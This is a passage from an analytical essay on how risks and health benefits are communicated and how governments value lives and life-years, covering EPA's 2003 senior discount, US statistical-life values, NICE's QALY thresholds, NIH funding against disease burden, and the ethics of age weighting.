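Modern experiments have mostly compared relative and absolute ways of stating risks. In *Using alternative statistical formats for presenting risks and risk reductions* (2011), Akl, Oxman and colleagues combined the results of 35 studies of patients, doctors and other people. Participants understood relative and absolute risk reductions about equally well, but they thought the same benefit was larger and found it more persuasive when it was stated as a relative reduction. Under the British pharmaceutical industry's guidelines, which Spiegelhalter cites, reports of clinical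 trials should not give relative risks without absolute ones.

Expressing a benefit as time adds another choice. A doctor could truthfully say that the statin in the earlier example lowers the mortality rate by 9 percent, raises the chance of surviving five years by 0.45 percentage points, adds four days of life within those five years, or adds about a year with lifelong treatment. Patients who hear only one of these statements may decide very differently depending on which one it is.

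Harmsen, Kristiansen and colleagues (2014) tested this with real patients in *Communicating risk using absolute risk reduction or prolongation of life formats*. They randomly assigned 23 Danish general practices to describe the benefit of statins as a reduction in absolute risk or as a longer life, and checked a prescription database to see which patients had collected the drug. Of the 128 patients who heard about absolute risk, 32 (25 percent) collected a statin, compared with 6 of the 112 (5 percent) who heard about longer life. The two groups were about equally confident in their decisions and satisfied with the explanation.

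The trial was small, but a fivefold difference in a real decision is hard to dismiss. We can't tell from the number of prescriptions which group decided better. Patients who heard about prolonged life may have understood that the average benefit was modest and decided it wasn't worth a daily pill. Or they may have imagined a short extension of frail old age, when the drug actually offers a small chance of avoiding a much earlier death.

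The second explanation repeats an easy mistake that d'Alembert made about inoculation. Spiegelhalter suggests that losing one year, from 80 to 79, looks unimpressive because people dismiss effects that seem far away. He quotes the novelist Kingsley Amis, who thought no pleasure worth giving up for two more years in a geriatric home.

Life expectancy does have advantages for informing people. Galesic and Garcia-Retamero (2011), in *Communicating consequences of risky behaviors*, found that people remembered changes in life expectancy better than changes in the risk of disease. Life expectancy also combines the chance of dying with the age at death, which readers would have to do themselves with a list of disease risks.

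Another approach is to describe the damage as something that has already happened. Parkes, Greenhalgh and colleagues (2008), in *Effect on smoking quit rate of telling patients their lung age*, tested the lung function of 561 smokers over 35 from five general practices in England. They told half the smokers their "lung age", the age of an average healthy person with the same result, and gave the other half only the raw measurement. A year later, tests confirmed that 13.6 percent of the first group had stopped smoking, compared with 6.4 percent of the second, or about one additional quitter for every 14 smokers told their lung age.

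Smokers whose lung age exceeded their actual age did not quit more often than those with normal results. The message may have worked by making the test memorable or prompting a better conversation, rather than by frightening people. Neither group received an estimate of years lost, so the trial provides little evidence about the effect of life-expectancy estimates. It does show that a measure in units of age can change behaviour when it describes a person's present condition.

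Spiegelhalter designed microlives to have a similar effect by expressing a distant loss as a daily one. He acknowledged in 2012 that researchers would need evaluation studies to measure any effect on behaviour.

As with cancer screening, patients may learn more from seeing the probability and the years separately. A doctor could say that about 1 patient in 220 would be alive after five years because of the statin, and that this patient would have perhaps 20 more years to live. The doctor could also give the average gain of about a month, so that patients can compare the statin with exercise or a change of diet.

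## Policy records: how governments count lives and life-years

A doctor can give a patient both the probability and the years, but a regulator who compares a rule's benefits with its cost usually needs a single figure. US agencies have mostly counted lives, valuing them equally at every age. In 2003 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) faced protests for valuing the lives of people over 70 less than those of younger people. In January 2026 it stopped putting any dollar value on deaths from fine particles and ozone. Britain's health service judges new medicines by the years of healthy life they add.

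### The senior discount of 2003

The dispute began with Clear Skies, the Bush administration's plan to reduce pollution from power plants. EPA estimated the plan's benefits in two ways. According to the Federalist Society, one used $6.1 million for each death prevented, whatever the person's age. The other used $3.7 million for people under 70 and $2.3 million, 37 percent less, for people over 70, as Seelye and Tierney reported in *E.P.A. Drops Age-Based Cost Studies* (2003). EPA also applied the age discount in its analysis of a rule on snowmobile emissions. Center for Effective Government's *EPA Blasted for 'Senior Death Discount'* (2003) traces the method to the White House budget office, where John Graham was in charge of reviewing regulations.

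Critics called the lower value placed on older people's lives the "senior death discount". They objected that it seemed to imply old people were worth less than others, and that it made rules protecting them look less worthwhile. Some protesters wore stickers that read "Senior Discount, 37% Off", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Placing Lower Value on Senior Lives Stirs Anger*. Older people raised the same objections at EPA's public hearings, and on 7 May 2003 the agency's head, Christine Todd Whitman, gave in. "EPA will not, I repeat, not, use age-adjusted analysis in decision making," she told an audience in Baltimore, according to Reason's *Cost of Living* (2003).

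EPA valued a 70-year-old's life 37 percent below a 40-year-old's. A constant value per life-year would have made the discount 61 percent. EPA therefore valued each of the 70-year-old's remaining years at about $144,000, compared with about $90,000 for each of the 40-year-old's.

The second method gave lower benefits mainly because it lowered the value of every death from $6.1 million to $3.7 million before applying the age discount. If half the people saved were over 70, the average value would fall by $3.1 million, and $2.4 million of this would come from the lower starting value. Even if all of them were over 70, the lower starting value would account for nearly two-thirds of the fall.

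Congress never passed Clear Skies, so it is hard to say whether the discount changed anything beyond the published estimates. The Los Angeles Times reported that Graham's valuations had helped shape several of the administration's actions. The outcry had a clearer and longer effect. The economists Thomas Kniesner and Kip Viscusi, quoted in the Consumer Product Safety Commission's *Withdrawal of Final Guidance for Estimating Value per Statistical Life* (2026), wrote in 2023 that agencies had avoided lower values for old people ever since. However, NRDC complained in *Cheapening the Value Of Life* that a 35 percent discount soon reappeared in a sensitivity analysis for a rule on diesel engines.

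### US values in 2026

Two US departments now use nearly the same value per statistical life. The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021), with figures updated in 2026, gives $14.2 million for 2025, up from $9.1 million for 2012. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) uses $14.1 million, or $14.10 per micromort, for deaths prevented in 2026, with a range from $6.6 million to $21.5 million (Kearsley 2026, *HHS Standard Values for Regulatory Analysis, 2026*). HHS started from a midpoint of $9.0 million in 2013, taken from a review of studies, and adjusted that value for inflation and rising incomes.

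HHS analysts also use a value per life-year when they measure a benefit as longer life expectancy. They divide the $14.1 million by a 40-year-old's remaining life expectancy, 40.7 years in the 2023 life table, after discounting the future years. Each year is worth $611,000 at a 3 percent discount rate and $1.03 million at 7 percent, because the higher rate leaves fewer discounted years to divide by.

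The choice between these two official values matters most for old people. An 80-year-old has about 8.1 discounted years left, which are worth $4.9 million at $611,000 each. For 80-year-olds, counting deaths prevented therefore gives nearly three times the benefit that counting life-years gives from the same facts. For 30-year-olds, counting life-years gives the larger benefit, but the difference is small, because their 25.8 discounted years are worth $15.8 million.

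In April 2024 the Consumer Product Safety Commission, which regulates products such as toys and furniture, issued guidance that valued the life of anyone under 18 at $26 million, twice the adult figure. In *New CPSC Guidance Will Double the Value We Place on Saving Children's Lives*, Commissioner Richard Trumka predicted that the policy would "save countless kids from horrible deaths".

The Commission withdrew the guidance in February 2026 and returned to one value for all ages. It said the evidence came from only four surveys, including one of parents in Milan and another in Orlando, and that these were about illness rather than product accidents. It objected that under the guidance the value of a person's safety would halve on their 18th birthday. It said no other agency used a higher value for children, and a court might strike down a rule that depended on one. It also worried that the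 same reasoning could lead it to neglect old people.

Counting life-years would not have produced a factor of two either. A ten-year-old has about 70 years left, 1.7 times as many as a 40-year-old, and discounting future years at 3 percent lowers the ratio to about 1.2. The doubling was based on what parents said they would pay to protect their children, not on how many years children have left.

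### Air pollution without a dollar value

Since 1981, presidents of both parties have told agencies to weigh the benefits of major rules against their costs, as Cecot, Coglianese and Dudley explain in *Valuing and Devaluing Regulatory Benefits* (2026). Most of the dollar benefit of air pollution rules usually came from preventing deaths, which EPA valued at roughly $11.7 million each, according to The Daily Beast's *Trump Goon Issues Jaw Dropping Insult to Value of Human Life* (2026). When EPA tightened the standard for fine particles in 2024, it predicted up to 4,500 fewer premature deaths and $46 billion in net health benefits in 2032.

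In January 2026, EPA (2026) said in its economic analysis of a gas turbine rule that it was "no longer monetizing benefits from PM2.5 [fine particles] and ozone". The agency will still estimate pollution in tons, and it says it may return to dollar values once it is confident in the modelling.

EPA's main reason was uncertainty. It argued that single estimates had given the public a false sense of precision, especially now that air is cleaner and the effects of small amounts of pollution are harder to measure. It also criticised its own shortcut of multiplying tons of pollution by a national average benefit per ton. A ton released near a city harms more people than one released in a desert, and air chemistry varies from place to place.

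The criticism of the shortcut is fair, but it supports better modelling or wider ranges. Resources for the Future's *How the US Environmental Protection Agency Got It Wrong About Monetizing Benefits* points out that EPA has published confidence ranges for decades and that outside scientists repeatedly reviewed its methods. Costs are uncertain too, yet EPA still reports them in dollars. Most evidence also suggests that the risk of death from fine particles keeps falling as the air gets cleaner, even below the legal limit.

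Susan Dudley, a specialist in regulation, thinks EPA used to exaggerate the benefits of reducing fine particles. But in *Valuing the Benefits of Reducing Fine Particles* (The Regulatory Review, 2026), she argued that the solution cannot be to ignore those benefits entirely. ABC News (2026) reported that EPA's head, Lee Zeldin, told critics the agency would still consider lives saved when it sets pollution limits.

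The turbine rule shows why it is difficult to consider lives without valuing them. EPA did not know how many large, efficient turbines companies would build under the rule. If they build two every five years, the rule saves about $34 million, and emissions of nitrogen oxides fall by a total of 765 tons by the end of 2032. If they build four, it saves about $87 million, but emissions rise by 220 tons. Nitrogen oxides help form both fine particles and ozone, so the larger saving comes with some damage to health. EPA's analysis gives no figure for that damage to compare with the extra $53 million in savings.

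Later decisions involve far more deaths. EPA repealed greenhouse gas standards for vehicles in February 2026 and for power plants in September. These standards also reduced ordinary air pollution. In November, Resources for the Future's *Losing the Endangerment Finding* estimated that the repeals, together with a proposed weakening of other vehicle standards, would cause 95,000 premature deaths between 2032 and 2050. For the power plant repeal, the lost health benefits were worth more than double the savings that EPA had estimated. If those deaths are given no value, the same repeal shows a large net gain. Valuing deaths at zero instead of at any of the usual values makes a much larger difference than counting years instead of lives.

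### Britain's price for a year of healthy life

The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) advises the National Health Service in England on which medicines are worth their price. It measures benefits in quality-adjusted life-years (QALYs), which count a year in poor health as a fraction of a year in full health. To find the fraction, NICE prefers to use a questionnaire about mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain and anxiety or depression. The scores come from members of the public, who judged how bad different combinations of answers would be.

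Suppose a new drug costs £50,000 more per patient than the existing treatment and adds two years of life with a quality-of-life score of 0.8. It provides 1.6 QALYs at £31,250 each. Until April 2026 NICE normally accepted medicines that cost up to £20,000 to £30,000 per QALY, so this one would have been slightly too expensive. The range then rose to £25,000 to £35,000, which includes the drug's cost per QALY.

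The government made this decision, the first change to the standard range since NICE began work in 1999. The Pharmaceutical Journal's *NICE cost-effectiveness thresholds increased as UK strikes trade deal with United States* reported it as part of a trade agreement. NICE already recommended 91 percent of the treatments it assessed, about 70 a year, and expects to approve another three to five a year.

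NICE can accept a higher price per QALY for treatments of the most severe diseases, and for ultra-rare diseases it uses a range of £100,000 to £300,000. But it applies no explicit discount for age, because counting QALYs already gives more weight to patients with more years to gain. At £35,000 per QALY, a cure that gives a patient 50 years of full health justifies spending £1.75 million before discounting, and one that gives nine years justifies £315,000. This difference is much larger than the one that provoked the protests in the United States.

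HHS values a QALY at $726,000, more than ten times NICE's limit, but the two figures measure different things. HHS derives its figure from what people would pay to reduce their own risks. NICE's limit is a rule for spending a fixed budget, so money spent on an expensive drug is not available for other patients. Economists have estimated that the health service can gain a QALY elsewhere for about £13,000. If they are right, when it buys a drug that costs £35,000 per QALY, other patients lose more than two QALYs for each one the drug provides. Raising the limit could then reduce the nation's health even though more medicines would become available.

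The US Affordable Care Act of 2010 prohibits Medicare, the public insurance programme for older and disabled people, from using a threshold of cost per quality-adjusted life-year (QALY) to decide coverage. Congress was responding to fears that using QALYs discriminates against disabled people.

### Research money and the burden of disease

Governments could also use deaths or years of life lost to divide money for medical research. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) apparently doesn't follow either measure closely. Gross, Anderson and Powe (1999) compared its spending on 29 conditions with several measures of the harm they caused. *The persistence of very low correlations between NIH research funding and disease burdens* (Carter and Gevorkian, 2025) repeated the comparison for 27 conditions with data from 1994 to 2019 and found very low correlations throughout.

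Carter and Gevorkian report that in the 1999 study, the number of people with a disease had little or no relation to funding, and neither deaths nor years of life lost predicted funding much better. Disability-adjusted life-years, which add time lived with illness to years lost by death, predicted it best. Measuring years lost instead of deaths would therefore not have made the spending look much more rational.

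Cancer is well funded overall, but the money is unevenly divided among its types. *Inequity of NIH Cancer Funding in the United States* covers 15 cancers from 2008 to 2023. For each disability-adjusted life-year per 100,000 people, neuroblastoma, a childhood cancer, received about $14 million and lung cancer about $300,000. Neuroblastoma's early deaths don't explain this gap, because the measure already counts the extra years that children lose. According to the study's model, stomach cancer was the most underfunded and brain cancer the most overfunded.

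The newest comparison, *Incidence, Mortality, and Federal Research Funding by Cancer Type in the US* (Mohindroo and Thomas, 2026), uses federal funding figures for 2025. AJMC (2026) reports that the most lethal cancers still receive disproportionately little funding.

Institute budgets allow a rough comparison for drug use. The National Cancer Institute receives a little over $7 billion a year, and the National Institute on Drug Abuse received about $1.7 billion in the mid-2020s. Dividing each budget by the deaths in 2024 and by the years of life lost in the section on death records gives the following figures.

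| | Cancer | Drug overdose |
|---|---|---|
| Research budget | $7 billion | $1.7 billion |
| Budget per death | about $11,000 | about $21,000 |
| Budget per year of life lost | about $750 | about $600 |

Drug research gets nearly twice as much money per death as cancer research, but somewhat less per year of life lost. These figures are crude, because the drug institute also studies smoking and other drug use that seldom causes an overdose, and other institutes also study cancer. Even so, campaigners for either cause could choose the unit that lets them truthfully claim it is underfunded.

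Neither ratio shows where the next dollar would do the most good. Keyfitz argued that this depends on both how many deaths the money could prevent and how many years of life each death takes. A disease may cause enormous losses even though researchers have no promising leads. The National Academies' *Aligning Investments in Therapeutic Development with Therapeutic Need* (2025) also notes that much public research is basic science. A discovery about how cells divide, for example, can't be assigned to a single disease.

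### Valuing the end of cancer

*The Economic Value of Eliminating Cancer* (Philipson, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) estimates that ending cancer deaths in the United States would be worth $197 trillion between 2030 and 2064, or $16,282 per person per year, by counting the years of life gained.

Philipson and colleagues first estimated future cancer deaths by multiplying the 2023 cancer death rate at each age by the projected population of that age in each future year. Without further progress, 30.7 million people would die of cancer over the 35 years, or about 880,000 a year. That annual figure is about 40 percent higher than in 2024 because the population will be larger and older.

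They then estimated how long each of these people would otherwise have lived, using remaining life expectancy from United Nations projections and reducing it to allow for the poorer survival of cancer patients. The total loss is 380 million life-years, or 12.4 per death.

In the main scenario, cancer deaths fall steadily from 2030, reach zero by 2040 and stay there. This saves 339 million of the 380 million life-years. Valuing each life-year at $580,000, a figure based on past US regulations, gives a total of $197 trillion.

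Three of the assumptions matter a great deal. The first is that cancer death rates would otherwise stay at their 2023 level. Philipson and colleagues note that the age-adjusted rate fell 32 percent between 1991 and 2019, or about 1.4 percent a year. If rates kept falling at that pace at every age, nearly 30 percent fewer deaths would be left to prevent by 2047.

The survival adjustment is harder to defend. It uses the average relative survival of patients with breast, colorectal, prostate and lung cancer, meaning their survival compared with that of similar people without cancer. If RS(5) is relative survival after five years, and l(0–5) is the time a person would normally live during those five years, the adjusted life expectancy is

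l(0–5) × RS(5) + l(5–10) × RS(10)/RS(5) + l(10–15) × RS(15)/RS(10) + l(15+) × RS(15).

The middle terms look wrong. The ratio RS(10)/RS(5) is the chance of surviving years 5 to 10 for someone who has already survived the first five, so it leaves out the risk of dying in those first five years. Suppose relative survival is 70 percent at 5 years, 60 percent at 10 and 55 percent at 15. The formula gives the four periods weights of 70, 86, 92 and 55 percent, as if patients were more likely to be alive in the second and third periods than in the first.

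A more basic problem works in the opposite direction. Relative survival is low because cancer kills patients, but in this scenario it kills no one after 2039. Some reduction may still be right, since many people with cancer are also at higher risk from other diseases, but relative survival after cancer does not measure that risk. If each prevented death saved 15 years, as the National Cancer Institute estimates, the total would be about a fifth higher.

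The value per year has the largest effect. Philipson and colleagues use a value close to HHS's $611,000, but HHS's figure applies to discounted years and they multiply theirs by undiscounted years. Dividing HHS's $14.1 million by the 40.7 undiscounted years gives $346,000 per year. The table below changes one assumption at a time. The totals after the first three rows are approximate recalculations from the published figures.

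| Assumption | Total value (trillions) |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | $197 |
| Main estimate, discounted to 2026 | $125 |
| Deaths fall by only 80 percent, over 20 years | $134 |
| Cancer death rates would have fallen by 1.4 percent a year anyway | $135 |
| 15 years saved per death | $238 |
| $285,000 per life-year (HHS's low value) | $97 |
| $346,000 per life-year (HHS's value without discounting) | $117 |
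| $14.1 million per death prevented, at any age | $386 |

Counting lives instead of life-years would nearly double the total, because most people who die of cancer are old. Philipson and colleagues note that their method gives more weight to saving a child than to saving an older person, although their formula for the dollar value leaves out everyone under 16. This omission hardly affects the total, because few people that young die of cancer.

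All these totals also apply a price for small risks to a very large change, and people might not be able to pay for that change at the same rate. The $16,282 per person per year is about a fifth of average income. People might well agree to pay it, but wage studies and surveys about risks of 1 in 10,000 can't establish that they would.

Philipson and colleagues also treat the end of cancer as an investment. They assume that success is certain and would cost $500 billion to $900 billion, a guess based on past research spending. They find a return of 570 to 1,024 percent a year. The return is high partly because deaths start falling almost as soon as the spending starts. If the first benefits came ten years later, the return would drop to roughly 35 percent a year. The estimate also leaves out the cost of treating patients and of caring for people who live longer.

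The conclusion that cancer research deserves more money still holds despite most of these objections. Even if $900 billion had only a 1 percent chance of ending cancer deaths, the discounted benefit would average about $1.25 trillion. The $197 trillion figure is much less reliable, and it can't show whether the next billion should go to cancer, heart disease or addiction.

### The ethics of lives and life-years

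A year after EPA dropped its discount, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein defended the idea behind it in *Lives, Life-Years, and Willingness to Pay* (2004), arguing that governments should count life-years because saving a young person usually does more good than saving an old one. He treated the dollar value of a life-year as a separate question, which the evidence on what people of different ages will pay does not settle.

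The usual objection to counting life-years is that each life counts equally. Sunstein replied that an equal value per life gives more weight to each year an old person has left than to each year a young person has left. He also denied that favouring the young resembles discrimination by race or sex, because everyone who is old was once young, so a policy that lasts a whole lifetime treats everybody alike. This argument is weaker for people who are already old when the policy begins, since it puts them at a disadvantage and they did not benefit from it when they were young.

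Some philosophers, notably John Harris, offer another argument for equality: anyone who wants to go on living loses everything by dying, so an old person's death is as great a loss to them as a young person's. This explains why a short future still deserves protection. But if length never matters, adding a month to one life is as good as adding 50 years to another, and few people would accept that. In the survey by Cropper and colleagues, most respondents favoured the young even more strongly than counting years of life would.

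Opponents of the 2003 discount also denied that anyone had to choose between saving the young and saving the old. The economists Robert Hahn and Scott Wallsten had defended the discount by describing a fire chief who cannot rescue both toddlers and old people. Center for Effective Government's *Graham Advises Agencies on Valuing Lives of Seniors* answered that a real town would buy enough pumps to save both. No town can buy enough pumps for every possible fire, so it still has to choose when it sets its budget. But the critics had a point about pollution rules. If EPA rejects a rule that would mainly save old people, the money stays with power companies and their customers and isn't used to save children. NICE faces the fire chief's problem more directly, because its decisions affect what a fixed budget can buy for other patients.

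The fair-innings argument, which the health economist Alan Williams developed in the 1990s, gives a different reason to favour the young. It holds that everyone is entitled to a normal span of life, perhaps 70 or 75 years. People who die earlier have missed part of their share, and people who live longer have had a bonus. Unlike a count of life-years, it is based on the years a person has already lived. Suppose a hospital can save either a 30-year-old who will then live 5 more years or a 70-year-old who will live 16. Counting life-years favours the 70-year-old, while the fair-innings argument favours the 30-year-old.

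A fixed span creates the same kind of abrupt drop at a set age as the discounts. EPA's value fell by $1.4 million on a person's 70th birthday, and the Consumer Product Safety Commission's would have halved at 18. Supporters can avoid the drop by using weights that decline gradually with age. They have a harder time saying how large the weights should be, or why a healthy 80-year-old with years left to enjoy should accept that they have already had enough life.

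Women live longer than men, so the two views can also favour different sexes. Counting years lost favours a woman of 70 over a man of 70 because she has more years to lose, while the fair-innings view favours men because they are less likely to live a full span. Anand and Reddy (2019), in *The Construction of the DALY*, argue that part of women's advantage is biological and that using one life table for both sexes understates what women lose. The Global Burden of Disease researchers chose a single table because they saw no reason to aim lower for men's health.

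Disabled people have perhaps the strongest complaint against QALYs. Suppose a man who uses a wheelchair has a quality-of-life score of 0.5. Extending his life by 20 years then counts as only 10 QALYs, compared with 20 for a man in full health. Harris called this double jeopardy, because the first man's disability becomes a reason not to save his life. Counting unadjusted life-years avoids this penalty if both men have the same life expectancy, but it still gives less weight to people whose disability or illness will shorten their lives.

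One reply is to count every year of a saved life as a full year and to use quality scores only for treatments that improve health. The Global Burden of Disease study does something similar. When a disabled man dies of tuberculosis at 40, in Anand and Reddy's example, the study counts all his lost years as healthy ones. But this approach is inconsistent. Saving the man in the wheelchair now counts as 20 QALYs and later curing his disability counts as another 10, for a total of 30, although he ends up with the same 20 healthy years as the other man. A health service can accept the inconsistency for the sake of equal treatment, but it is then no longer simply maximising years of healthy life.
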